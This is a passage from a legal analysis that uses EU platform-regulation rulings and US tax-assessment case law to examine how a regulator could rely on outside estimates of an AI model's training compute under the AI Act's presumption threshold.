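Large platforms pay the Commission an annual fee for supervising them, and each platform's fee has to be proportionate to its number of users. For the 2023 fees, the Commission applied a common method to all the platforms, using data from Sensor Tower and Similarweb instead of the platforms' own figures. It attached a description of the method to each company's fee decision. Meta and TikTok challenged their fee decisions, and the General Court annulled them on 10 September 2025.

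In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court sided with the Commission on the choice of data. TikTok had argued that the Commission should use the figures that platforms reported, and ask for more information if those figures seemed incomplete or wrong. The fee rules list the same three kinds of evidence as Article 33(4), and the court found no order of priority among them. The Commission didn't have some platforms' figures and had good reason to doubt that the others were comparable, so it could use the outside data.

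This is useful support for outside estimates, but an error that leaves a fee unchanged can still make a designation wrong. As the court pointed out, the fee depends only on a platform's size relative to the others. If the analytics companies overestimated every platform's users by 40%, each platform would still have the same share of the total and pay the same fee. But a platform with 35 million users would appear to have 49 million, and the Commission could wrongly designate it. The court's reading of "any other information available" probably applies to both decisions, but its confidence in the estimates may not extend to designations.

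The Commission lost because of how it adopted the method. The DSA requires it to set out the detailed method for calculating fees in a delegated act. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting such an act, and the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can object before it takes effect. The Commission had adopted a delegated act on fees, but for counting users the act only listed the three kinds of evidence. The Commission put the actual method in an annex to each fee decision, which avoided that scrutiny.

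The Commission argued that the annex merely explained its reasoning. It also said that a detailed method would need updating every year as estimation techniques changed, and that the Commission had to protect the analytics companies' confidential data. The court disagreed, reasoning that the annex was a general rule because it was long and detailed and applied to every platform. The DSA already provided for the counting method to change with the market and let the Commission make those changes through delegated acts. Moving the method to a delegated act wouldn't reveal the confidential data, because the annex didn't contain it.

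Meta and TikTok still had to pay after the annulment. The court kept the fee decisions in effect until the Commission replaced them, because an immediate refund could have left the Commission without the money for supervision.

### One firm's estimate or a method for all

The two fee judgments came a week after *Zalando* and are not perfectly consistent with it. In *Zalando*, the court held that the rules on counting users were clear enough for designation even without a delegated act. In the fee cases, it held that the number of users must have the same meaning throughout the DSA, whether the Commission is designating a platform or charging it a fee. Garot concludes that the Commission now has to adopt a single method for both purposes. She credits the legal scholar Martin Husovec with noticing the irony that the Commission's original proposal for the DSA included such a duty, which the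 legislature then made optional.

A narrower reading seems more likely to hold for designations. Under the DSA, the Commission "may" adopt a delegated act on counting users for designation, but "shall" adopt one on calculating fees. The court also objected to a general method that applied to every platform. An estimate of one platform's users, based on reasons specific to that platform, is much easier to defend as part of an individual decision.

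If EU courts took the same approach to compute, the Commission could probably estimate M's total from its chips and training time in a decision about M alone. Its legal position would be weaker if it announced that it would apply Epoch's benchmark method to every developer that didn't disclose its compute. That rule would be fairer because it would treat all developers alike, but it would need a clearer legal basis.

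### Where the court cases stand

Most of these disputes aren't over. The table also includes Amazon, which lost a separate challenge to its designation.

| Platform | Result in the General Court | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zalando | Lost, September 2025 | Zalando's appeal pending |
| Amazon | Lost, November 2025 | Amazon's appeal and the Commission's cross-appeal pending |
| Meta and TikTok | Won, September 2025 | Commission's appeals pending |
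| Pornhub | No judgment yet | Pending in the General Court |
| XVideos and XNXX | No judgment, cases removed in February 2026 | Closed |
| Stripchat | Lost, October 2026 | Technius can appeal until late December |

The Commission's appeals also delay its deadline for fixing the fees. After the judgments, a spokesperson said the Commission had 12 months to adopt a delegated act (Insurance Journal, 2025). But under the TikTok judgment, the 12 months start only when that judgment becomes final, which can't happen while the appeal is pending.

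Appeals to the Court of Justice are limited to questions of law, so the Court won't recount Zalando's visitors. It can decide whether the Commission was entitled to count all of them because Zalando couldn't separate them.

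## ByteDance and how hard it is to rebut a presumption

Most disputes under the Digital Services Act are about how many users a platform has. In its court case under a related law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), TikTok's owner ByteDance accepted the user count but argued that the Commission had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The AI Act guidelines borrow the DMA's wording on rebuttal, so the case is a useful guide to how a court might treat a provider that tries to rebut the compute presumption.

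### Three thresholds and an exception

The DMA puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large digital companies that other businesses depend on to reach consumers. A company must meet three requirements to count as a gatekeeper. All three are vague, so the law sets a numerical threshold for each and presumes that a company over the threshold meets the requirement.

| Requirement | Threshold that creates the presumption |
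|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
| Its service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
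| Its position is entrenched and durable, or soon will be | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three years |

Under Article 3(5), a company over the thresholds can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is an exception. If the arguments "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, the Commission can open a market investigation. Otherwise, it can reject the arguments immediately.

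ByteDance notified the Commission in July 2023. It disputed the third threshold and argued that the presumptions did not hold for TikTok in any case. The Commission designated it nine weeks later without an investigation. ByteDance no longer disputed any of the thresholds by the time the case reached court. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, almost three times the number required. The General Court (2024) dismissed the company's challenge in *Bytedance v Commission*.

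### What ByteDance argued

ByteDance argued that its impact on the EU market was small because its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion and its market value came mainly from China. The court said that a company can use wealth from China to strengthen its position in Europe. ByteDance claimed that cultural and regulatory barriers held back its Asian businesses in the EU, but it produced no evidence that these barriers stopped it from benefiting from that wealth.

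The court did fault the Commission for calling ByteDance's low EU turnover irrelevant. Combined with other good evidence, the low turnover might have helped to show that ByteDance had little presence in the EU. But ByteDance's other evidence on this point had failed, so the mistake made no difference.

ByteDance also argued that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, it had no "ecosystem" of connected services to keep users from leaving, but it offered little more than the assertion. The court accepted that a company doesn't have to take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption. But ByteDance could have listed its EU services and explained how they were connected, and was in the best position to do so. In any case, TikTok had reached about half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years, which suggested it hadn't needed an ecosystem.

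The court also faulted the Commission for finding that ByteDance had an ecosystem, including its video editor CapCut, without first giving the company a chance to respond. This infringed ByteDance's right to be heard. The court still upheld the decision because the Commission's other reasons were sufficient even if ByteDance had no ecosystem.

The company's best numbers were about "multi-homing", which means using several competing services at once. About 82% of TikTok's users were also on Instagram and 77% were on Facebook, while only 48% of Instagram's users and 38% of Facebook's were on TikTok. ByteDance argued that this imbalance showed TikTok's users were not locked in. The court replied that multi-homing is normal on social networks, and that the imbalance was to be expected because Facebook and Instagram had been in the EU for much longer.

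Arithmetic supports the court. The people who use both TikTok and Instagram are 82% of TikTok's users and 48% of Instagram's, so TikTok must have 48/82, or 59%, as many users as Instagram. The same calculation for Facebook gives 38/77, or 49%. The imbalance therefore follows from the platforms' sizes and is no further evidence of whether TikTok's users could easily leave. Figures on how long people spent on each platform would have been more useful, but ByteDance hadn't supplied any, and the Commission had found that people spent more time on TikTok.

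ByteDance told the court that TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined users of nine platforms. It hadn't given the Commission this comparison, so the court refused to consider it. The court added that the comparison was flawed because it included services such as YouTube that the DMA puts in a different category.

ByteDance also argued that TikTok earned little from advertising and that businesses barely used it. The court held that the Commission had made a third mistake by calling the advertising evidence irrelevant, since businesses often reach customers through advertisements. But ByteDance's figures on business activity covered only companies that had formally registered with TikTok, a small share of its business users. The figures also didn't show how much companies relied on unpaid videos or influencers. The Commission had made this criticism too, so its mistake again had no effect on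 the outcome.

Finally, ByteDance argued that its position wasn't entrenched, because Meta's Reels and Alphabet's Shorts had copied TikTok and were growing quickly. The court pointed out that TikTok was still growing too. It also held that the main question under the DMA is whether companies that aren't gatekeepers can compete, so competition from Meta and Alphabet didn't help ByteDance's case. ByteDance mentioned smaller rivals at the hearing, but its chart showed only when those rivals had launched their imitations of TikTok.

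### "A high degree of plausibility"

ByteDance argued that raising doubts or offering prima facie evidence should be enough to get an investigation. The General Court set a much stricter standard, requiring arguments that undermine the presumptions with "a high degree of plausibility", though it attached no percentage to this. The court said it would have been an error to require the company to disprove a presumption conclusively. The evidence doesn't have to be numerical, but it must relate directly to the presumptions. General complaints that designation would hurt a challenger or defeat the purpose of the law don't count.

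The ruling also helps interpret the AI Act guidelines' phrase "burden of adducing evidence", which sounds like a burden of production. The DMA's preamble uses the same phrase, and the court treated it as a burden of proof with a high standard. If the court reads the guidelines the same way, a provider will have to do much more than produce some contrary evidence.

But the DMA's standard determines whether the Commission should investigate, and a company that meets it can still lose afterwards. The AI Act has no such stage between a provider's arguments and the Commission's decision, so the same test would decide the whole dispute. That is a reason for a court to apply it less strictly under the AI Act.

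### The appeal

ByteDance appealed in September 2024, complaining among other things that the judgment made the presumption about market impact "de facto irrebuttable" (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 26 September 2024 by Bytedance Ltd*, 2024). Fifteen judges heard the case in May 2026. ByteDance argued at the hearing that the General Court had merged two legal tests into one that was too hard to meet (Wolters Kluwer, *Take a big basket everyone looks small*). On multi-homing, the Commission replied that particular groups of users might still depend on TikTok (Foo, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*, 2026).

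In October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended dismissing the appeal. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and said it requires arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". As a safeguard for companies, Biondi added that the Commission must open an investigation if their arguments meet the standard. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and doesn't bind the Court, which had yet to rule that autumn.

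The standard has little precedent. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one, the judgment under appeal. He contrasts the DMA with ordinary EU competition law, where the authority must prove an infringement and a company can give the court new evidence. The legislature chose the DMA's approach because it wanted quick designations. It is less clear that the AI Act needs to be as strict.

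### Why Bing and Edge escaped

Some companies have managed to rebut the presumptions. Microsoft's search engine Bing and browser Edge met the user thresholds, but in February 2024, after a market investigation, the Commission decided not to designate them. It made the same decision about Microsoft's advertising service and Apple's iMessage.

Microsoft rebutted the presumption for Bing and Edge by giving the Commission data on the whole category of service as well as on its own product. Bing accounted for 3.6% of search engine activity and Edge for 5.8% of browser activity. The General Court used these figures to explain why TikTok was different.

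| Service | Size compared with a leading rival | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 25 times smaller than Google Search | Not designated |
| Edge | Ten times smaller than Chrome | Not designated |
| TikTok | About half the size of Facebook or Instagram | Designated |

ByteDance hadn't given the Commission comparable data about TikTok. Such data would probably not have changed the outcome, because a service half the size of Facebook is still very big. Another company's service can have more than 45 million users and still be minor compared with its rivals, but that company has to supply the figures that show it.

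The browser maker Opera challenged the decision on Edge, arguing that Edge is a gateway because Windows users have to go through it to download another browser, no matter how few keep using it afterwards. The General Court rejected the challenge in September 2026, ruling that the Commission "did not err" in accepting Microsoft's arguments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). The court has now upheld the Commission both for rejecting a rebuttal and for accepting one, so a company's best chance is to persuade the Commission in the first place.

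No court has tested the iMessage rebuttal. The General Court ruled Apple's legal actions over the Commission's iMessage decisions inadmissible in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

### Marketplace and stale data

Meta had more success than ByteDance by attacking the facts behind a presumption. In June 2026 the General Court upheld the designation of Meta's messaging service, Messenger, but annulled the designation of Marketplace, its service for buying and selling goods. The Commission had used data from the previous three years, but Meta changed Marketplace at the end of July 2023, just before the designation. Digital Watch's *EU court annuls Meta Marketplace designation* explains that Meta limited how many listings each user could publish, which removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify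 business users. The court held that the Commission should have taken this change into account.

Meta gained little in practice because the Commission had already dropped Marketplace from its list in April 2025, when the service no longer had enough business users, as Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation* (2026) reports. But the judgment matters for disputes over compute because it shows that the court can be strict about the facts that trigger a presumption, even though rebutting one is hard.

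### When the number itself is in doubt

The strict standard in *ByteDance* applies to a company that is over the thresholds and wants an exception. If M's developer says that it used only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it is denying that the AI Act's presumption applies, not asking for an exception to it. So the Commission can't use the "high degree of plausibility" standard to make up for a weak estimate of M's compute.

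The two questions can still combine badly for the developer. Suppose that 60% of models above 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities, and that 20% of models below it do. M is 69% likely to be above the line, so the chance that it has these capabilities is

0.69 × 0.6 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.476,

or about 48%. Yet the Commission could win. It could first establish that M is more likely than not to be over the threshold. The presumption would then apply, and the developer couldn't rebut it by pointing out that 40% of models over the threshold lack high-impact capabilities. M would have the extra duties even though it probably doesn't have the capabilities that justify them. That may be acceptable if wrongly exempting a model is worse than wrongly regulating one. Otherwise, a presumption that is this hard to rebut calls for better evidence of the compute figure.

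M's developer might do better with an argument like Microsoft's, since the AI Act also compares a model with the most advanced ones. If the estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is right, M was trained with 1/25 of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the same ratio as between Bing and Google Search. But if M used 2 × 10^26, the estimate for Grok 4 is only 2.5 times as high, which puts M closer to TikTok's position. The developer would have to disclose its own figure to make the argument convincing. It would also need benchmark results, because a newer model can do more with less compute.

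The developer's case would probably also get stronger over time. The court relied heavily on TikTok's rapid growth, but a finished model's training compute stays the same unless its developer trains it further. As other companies release more capable models, M falls further behind, and the presumption becomes a less reliable indicator of its capabilities.

The court's remark that ByteDance was in the best position to describe its own services applies even more strongly to a developer's training compute. Asking a developer for its chip records is hardly an "excessive or unrealistic" step. But the court was describing a company that already had the burden of proof. The remark supports asking M's developer for the compute figure, but it doesn't require the developer to prove it.

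The Commission would also have to show the developer the estimate before relying on it. It failed to consult ByteDance about the ecosystem finding, but the court upheld its decision because the other reasons for it were sufficient. If an outside estimate were the only evidence that M crossed 10^25 FLOP, the same failure could easily lead a court to annul the decision. The developer would also have a good case for giving the court its own figure for the first time, because under *ByteDance* a company can submit new evidence on a point it had no chance to answer earlier.

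## Tax assessments built from estimates

Under the AI Act, the presumption helps the European Commission only after someone has established how much compute a model used. US tax law applies a presumption to the figure itself. When the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides that someone owes more tax, courts generally presume that its figure is correct, even if it is an estimate, and the taxpayer has to prove it wrong.

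Courts usually trace the rule to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Welch v. Helvering* (1933). Welch had been secretary of a grain company that went bankrupt. He became a commission agent, paid some of the company's old debts to win back its customers, and deducted the payments as business expenses. The IRS commissioner refused the deduction on the ground that the payments were closer to an investment in Welch's reputation. The Court agreed, noting that the commissioner's ruling had "the support of a presumption of correctness". The case wasn't about estimates, since nobody disputed how much Welch had paid. The Court also didn't explain why the presumption exists.

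Courts presume that an IRS assessment is correct. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, said in *Portillo v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1991) that they do so because the government needs to collect revenue quickly and because the presumption encourages taxpayers to keep records. The taxpayer must produce evidence and then persuade the court, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the IRS is wrong. If M's regulator had the same presumption, its estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would stand until the developer disproved it.

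### Rebuilding income without records

The IRS can estimate the income of someone with poor records by adding up bank deposits, comparing cash spending with reported income, or using the net-worth method, which is based on the idea that people who get richer must have had income.

A hypothetical café owner reports $60,000 of taxable income. The IRS values her property at what she paid for it, so a rise in house prices doesn't count as income.

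| | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at cost | $250,000 | $330,000 |
| Debts | $150,000 | $130,000 |
| Net worth | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Her net worth rose by $100,000. She also spent $40,000 on living expenses, so she must have received at least $140,000. If $15,000 of that was a gift from her parents, which isn't taxable income, $125,000 is left. She reported $60,000, so the IRS claims that she hid $65,000.

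The result depends heavily on the opening figure. If she had $50,000 in a drawer at the start of the year and the IRS missed it, her real gain was $50,000 smaller and the calculated hidden income falls to $15,000. A 10% error in her opening assets, or $25,000, changes the calculated hidden income by 38%. Compute estimates are less sensitive to such errors because they multiply their inputs instead of subtracting one large number from another. A 10% error in the chip count changes the estimate by 10%.

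In *Holland v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the net-worth method could support a criminal conviction. Marion Holland and his wife had bought a hotel, and within three years their apparent net worth grew by about $113,000 while they reported about $31,000 of taxable income. They said they had started with $113,000 in cash, mostly in $100 bills.

The government had no direct evidence against this story, but it showed that the Hollands had lived through years of hardship while supposedly owning most of the cash. They had left $35,000 of debts unpaid and lost their furniture over a balance of $92.20. They had also paid for improvements to the hotel in instalments and small bills. Holland's tax returns, which the government checked back to 1913, showed too little income for him to have saved so much. The jury convicted the couple of evading tax for 1948, and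 the Court upheld the verdict.

But the Court called the method "so fraught with danger for the innocent" that judges must examine its use closely. It required the government to establish the opening net worth with reasonable certainty and to show a likely taxable source for the increase. In the Hollands' case the source was the hotel, whose reported profits had dropped to about a quarter of the previous owner's. In *United States v. Massei* (1958), the Court held that the government need not show a likely source if it rules out every non-taxable one. The prosecution must also tie the income to a particular year and prove that the taxpayer acted wilfully.

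The most useful safeguard for compute estimates is that a judge may treat a taxpayer's explanation as true if investigators could reasonably have checked it but didn't. Suppose M's developer said that 60% of the chips in the estimate were serving customers, and named the cloud company that could confirm it. A regulator that didn't follow this up would have to accept the claim, which would cut its estimate from 2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer could therefore respond to the estimate without opening all its records. It would still have to respond, because the Court added that once the government has established its case, "the defendant remains quiet at his peril".

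The Court also worried about jurors who take summary charts into the jury room, since "bare figures have a way of acquiring an existence of their own". The same warning applies to databases of compute estimates, where an estimate graded speculative can look as solid as one graded confident once someone copies the number without its grade.

### When the presumption fails

A taxpayer can defeat an assessment without proving what the right figure is. In *Helvering v. Taylor* (1935), Taylor had bought four utility companies for $96,030 and exchanged them for preferred and common shares in a new holding company. He later received $99,000 for the preferred shares. He subtracted the whole purchase price and reported a gain of $2,970. The IRS subtracted only about half the price, which raised the gain to about $50,000. It had divided the price between the preferred and common shares based on what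 the utilities sold for in 1928, although Taylor's evidence showed that the utilities' entire increase in value came after he received the shares.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that Taylor didn't have to pay a tax he had shown to be arbitrary and excessive, even though he couldn't prove the correct amount. The majority sent the case back for more evidence about a fair split. Justice Stone dissented, arguing that an assessment should stand unless the taxpayer shows how much to reduce it. If a taxpayer challenging an assessment in the Tax Court now shows that the IRS's figure is arbitrary, the IRS has to prove the correct amount.

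The rule in *Taylor* would help a secretive developer, which could defeat an estimate by showing that the regulator had counted the wrong data centre, without revealing its own total. The regulator would therefore need the power to demand the developer's records, or the case would end without establishing the figure.

The IRS can also lose the presumption by having no evidence. In *United States v. Janis* (1976), police had seized betting records from a suspected bookmaker under a defective warrant, and the IRS used them to estimate the betting tax he owed. The agency extended a five-day sample over 77 days, according to PastPaperHero's study guide to the case. The U.S. Supreme Court let the IRS use the records in the civil tax case despite the illegal seizure. It reasoned that without them the assessment would be "naked" and "without any foundation whatsoever", so the usual burden of proof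 might not apply.

The Ninth Circuit's *Weimerskirch v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1979) applied that idea to an actual naked assessment. The IRS claimed that Johnny Weimerskirch had sold heroin. Its agent multiplied 70 quarter-spoons a week by $30 and subtracted $900 for the cost of the drug, which gave a profit of $1,200 a week, or $30,000 over 25 weeks. The arithmetic was correct, but the IRS called no witnesses and offered no evidence that Weimerskirch had sold any heroin. It also refused to name the two confidential informants who had given it information.

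The Ninth Circuit refused to apply the presumption because the IRS first needed some evidence connecting the taxpayer to the activity. It contrasted his case with an earlier one in which the taxpayer had been convicted of selling heroin, had sold drugs to a federal agent, and had talked to him about her business. The U.S. Tax Court took the same approach in *Jackson v. Commissioner* (1979), where the assessment rested entirely on an unreliable informant. The IRS couldn't rely on the presumption even though Jackson's own testimony wasn't credible either.

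This is a low bar, and an estimate of M's compute from its chips and training time would clear it easily.

### When someone else reports the figure

Many tax disputes start with a report from a third party. American businesses tell the IRS what they paid contractors, often on a Form 1099, and the IRS compares the forms with the contractors' own returns. When the two don't match, the IRS has conflicting figures, as a regulator would if a cloud company's account of a training run contradicted the developer's.

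Ramon Portillo painted houses in El Paso, Texas. He reported receiving $10,800 in 1984 from a contractor named Navarro, who had reported paying him $35,305 on a Form 1099. Portillo couldn't check his ledger because someone had stolen it from his truck. Navarro had copies of cheques for $13,925 and claimed to have paid the other $21,380 in cash, but he had no records of the cash payments. Portillo admitted that he had mistakenly left out $3,125 paid by cheque and denied receiving anything more.

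An IRS reviewer thought the evidence was weak and recommended checking Navarro's own tax return. That was sensible, because a contractor can usually deduct what it pays subcontractors and may gain by overstating those payments. The agent handling the case replied that Portillo had to prove he hadn't received the cash. The IRS demanded $8,473 in tax plus penalties, and the Tax Court upheld the demand.

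The Fifth Circuit reversed this part of the decision because the IRS had compared two forms and arbitrarily chosen to believe Navarro's. To get the presumption, the IRS needed to look for other support, such as Portillo's bank deposits, spending or net worth. Two years later, in *Portillo v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1993), the Fifth Circuit held that the IRS also had to pay reasonable litigation costs. The agency argued that Navarro was more believable than Portillo, but the court replied that this wasn't the issue, because one person's unsupported word isn't enough.

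The *Portillo* ruling doesn't help people who have never denied receiving the payments. In *Parker v. CIR* (1997), an unpublished Fifth Circuit decision, a couple had filed no tax returns for four years. The IRS claimed more than $80,000 in taxes and penalties, based on forms from the people who had paid them. The Parkers cited *Portillo* and argued that the agency should have investigated. The court disagreed because the Parkers had made no sworn statement, whereas Portillo had sworn to a different figure on his return. It also fined them $2,000 for a frivolous appeal. In a 2003 case, the Fifth Circuit rejected the argument that a taxpayer can shift the burden of proof just by calling an assessment arbitrary.

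Congress wrote a version of the *Portillo* rule into law in 1996. Section 6201(d), in the U.S. Code's *Assessment* (2014) chapter, applies in court when a taxpayer raises a "reasonable dispute" about income that a third party reported. The taxpayer must have cooperated fully with the IRS, including by giving timely access to witnesses and documents that it reasonably requested. The IRS must then produce "reasonable and probative information" in addition to the third party's report. This is only a burden of production, so the taxpayer may still have to persuade the court once the IRS meets it.

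*Proving a Negative* (Tax Notes, 2017) describes many more disputes over Form 1099 than its author, a lawyer who worked in a legal clinic for taxpayers, expected to find on two Tax Court calendars. An IRS computer finds a mismatch between the form and the tax return, and the agency asks the taxpayer either to agree to more tax or to prove the form wrong. Most of the forms are probably right, and some of the clinic's clients remembered the income once they saw more details. Others were victims of identity theft who knew nothing about the supposed payment and couldn't make the company that reported it explain or correct the form. The IRS is better able to get an explanation. The article suggests that taxpayers raise the dispute during the audit and then make a formal settlement offer, because the IRS may then have to pay their legal fees if it can't support the form.

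A similar rule could work for compute. Suppose a cloud company reports that M's developer used 9 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer replies that a third of the hours went to serving customers, which leaves 8.6 × 10^24 for training. The cloud company knows how many hours it billed but perhaps not what the chips were doing. The regulator could rely on the bill alone if the developer refused to share its job logs, but would need further evidence if the developer shared them.

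An outside research group's estimate deserves less weight than the cloud bill. Navarro took part in the transactions he reported, whereas researchers usually infer what happened at a company they have never dealt with. It would be odd to let a regulator rely on their estimate more freely than the IRS can rely on a Form 1099.

### Records, cooperation and the taxpayer's own estimates

In 1998 Congress went further and let taxpayers shift the burden of persuasion to the IRS. Under section 7491, the U.S. Code's *Burden of proof* provision, the IRS must prove its case on a factual issue if the taxpayer introduces "credible evidence". The burden stays with a taxpayer who failed to keep the required records, back up any items that need it, or cooperate with reasonable requests. US wage law has a related rule for employers who kept no records of their workers' hours.

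Tax Notes' *CRS Describes Burden of Proof Provisions in TBOR3* quotes Congress's explanation that evidence is credible if the court believes it and it would be enough to decide the issue if the other side offered none. The burden-of-proof rule also excludes companies, trusts and partnerships worth more than $7 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taxpayer Bill of Rights 3*. A developer that can spend $14 million on a training run would probably exceed that limit.

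Section 7491(a) probably changes few results. The standard is still a preponderance of the evidence, so shifting the burden of proof matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced, and a taxpayer with good records and credible evidence will often have the stronger case already. The section may be useful mainly because it gives taxpayers a reason to keep records.

A less well-known part of the section is more relevant to M. The IRS always has the burden of proof if it reconstructs an individual's income "solely through the use of statistical information on unrelated taxpayers". For example, it can't assume that a waiter earned the city's average tips and make him disprove it. A compute estimate based only on other developers' spending has the same weakness. The benchmark method is harder to classify because its curve comes from other models but the test scores are M's own.

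Taxpayers sometimes want to use estimates too. In *Cohan v. Commissioner* (1930), the Broadway star George M. Cohan had kept no proper account of his travel and entertainment expenses. He had clearly spent something, so another federal appeals court told the tax board to estimate the amount instead of allowing no deduction. The board could lean towards a low figure, because Cohan was to blame for the uncertainty. Congress has since required proper records for travel and most similar expenses, but courts still apply the rule to other costs.

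Portillo tried to use the Cohan rule to deduct paint costs he couldn't document. He had claimed $30,917 for supplies and other costs, and the IRS disallowed $7,462 because he had no invoices for eighteen weeks. He said the paint store had promised to keep the invoices and had lost some. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Tax Court's refusal to estimate the missing costs, since nothing showed that he had bought supplies in those weeks. It also upheld a negligence penalty, because Portillo couldn't transfer his duty to keep records to the store. The IRS also lost on a figure that it had offered without evidence.

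On the same reasoning, a developer with missing logs could ask a regulator to accept an estimate of the compute it used for exempt purposes, such as failed experiments. The developer would first have to show that the experiments took place. The regulator could then choose a figure near the low end of the plausible range, so more of the total would count towards the threshold.

### The same estimate with more at stake

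An estimate that is good enough to collect tax may be too weak to support a punishment. In tax fraud cases, the burden of proof shifts to the government and the standard rises.

| Consequence | Who has to persuade the court | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the tax | Usually the taxpayer | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Civil penalty for fraud | IRS | Clear and convincing evidence |
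| Criminal conviction for evasion | Prosecution | Beyond a reasonable doubt |

For lesser penalties on individuals, such as those for negligence, section 7491(c) makes the IRS produce some evidence that the penalty applies.

The Fifth Circuit's *Estate of Robert W. Lisle v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2003) shows how the same evidence can be enough to uphold a tax but not a fraud penalty. The IRS accused Lisle, a former executive at the insurer Prudential, of taking a share of kickbacks that moved through a network of companies and trusts. The Tax Court found that he had fraudulently hidden about $1.28 million. The appeals court upheld the tax for the years still open to assessment but rejected the fraud penalty because the evidence wasn't clear and convincing. Litigation over the scheme continued for years, so the opinion is a better guide to the standards of proof than to what Lisle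 did.

The presumption also doesn't help the IRS when it seeks a fraud penalty. The IRS has to prove that the taxpayer underpaid, and can't rely on the taxpayer's failure to disprove the assessment. *Holland* shows that a reconstruction can still meet the highest standard of proof if investigators do enough work, though the jury that convicted Marion Holland of evasion acquitted him of the same charge for 1946 and 1947.

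"Clear and convincing" can be treated as roughly 75% probability, and "beyond a reasonable doubt" as roughly 95%. If an estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, it would have to be above 10^25 FLOP to justify ordinary duties, 2.6 × 10^25 to justify a civil penalty and 10^26 to justify a conviction. M's estimate of 2 × 10^25 would be enough only for the duties.

### Human-rights limits on presumptions

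European human-rights law also allows presumptions against someone who faces punishment, within limits. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man had collected a trunk containing cannabis at a Paris airport. He said he had expected a parcel of food. A French appeal court gave him the benefit of the doubt on the drug-importing charge but upheld his conviction for a customs offence, for which the law presumed that anyone who possessed smuggled goods was responsible.

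In Salabiaku v France, the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the presumption of innocence. Countries can use presumptions of fact or law in criminal cases within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The French courts had considered Salabiaku's evidence and hadn't applied the presumption automatically.

*Janosevic v Sweden* (2002) is closer to a dispute over compute. The Swedish tax authority decided that Janosevic, a taxi operator, had understated his income. It estimated the correct amount and added surcharges, generally 20% or 40% of the extra tax. The Court treated the surcharges as criminal penalties for human-rights purposes. Swedish law imposed them for incorrect information without requiring proof of intent, and Janosevic had to show a reason for reducing or cancelling them.

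The Court accepted this arrangement because a tax system that depends on what taxpayers report needs some penalty for wrong information, and because Janosevic could ask the Swedish courts to cancel the surcharges. But it found that Sweden had violated his right of access to a court, because the tax authority had started collecting the money while it delayed the review he needed before a court could hear his case.

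These cases suggest that a legislature could presume that a good outside estimate of compute is correct, even where a fine under the AI Act might follow, if the developer had a real chance to rebut it first. The developer could do so with its own records, so this presumption would be easier to defend than one that a traveller knew what was in a trunk. A rule that made the estimate conclusive, or collected the fine before anyone heard the developer, would be much harder to justify.

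### Does the presumption invite careless assessments?

Critics of the tax presumption argue that an agency has little reason to investigate if courts will assume it is right. The agent in Portillo's case, for example, declined to make an obvious check because the burden of proof was on the taxpayer. Courts generally don't examine the basis for an assessment, even if it rests on hearsay, so careless work may never be discovered. Another court, in a passage the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Weimerskirch*, complained that the government's position would support "the most arbitrary of assessments" whenever a taxpayer couldn't prove a negative.

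Most assessments never reach a judge. Tax Notes cites figures from some years earlier in which only 3% of IRS notices led to a Tax Court petition. An IRS manager had concluded from such numbers that it wasn't worth explaining the notices better. Some people who received the other 97% presumably owed the money, but others may have paid because a dispute would have cost more.

The argument for the presumption is that taxpayers have the records, and that without it those who kept none would do best. In *Holland*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted its earlier warning against making "skilful concealment" an "invincible barrier to proof". Courts have discouraged careless assessments by requiring a minimum of evidence and, in Portillo's case, by ordering the IRS to pay costs.

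I.e., the presumption works best against someone who could easily disprove a wrong figure.

That description fits a developer with complete job logs, but not Weimerskirch, who had to show that he hadn't sold heroin. Even a developer would struggle to prove that it hadn't done another training run on some other company's chips, so a regulator that suspects such a run should need evidence of it.

The reply also depends on people having a legal duty to keep the records. American taxpayers have that duty whatever they earn. A developer that believes its model is below 10^25 FLOP is only expected to monitor compute under the Commission's guidelines, which aren't legally binding. If a legislature wants to presume that an outside estimate is correct, it should first require every developer that might be near the threshold to keep a record of its training compute.

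## Unpaid wages when the employer kept no records

American wage law has had a record-keeping duty of this kind since 1938. The Fair Labor Standards Act entitles most workers to one and a half times their usual pay for hours beyond 40 in a week, and it requires every employer it covers to record how long each employee works. If an employer doesn't keep these records, workers may know they did unpaid work but be unable to prove how long it took. Courts let those workers estimate the time, and the employer then has to rebut the estimate.

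### The pottery workers' lost minutes

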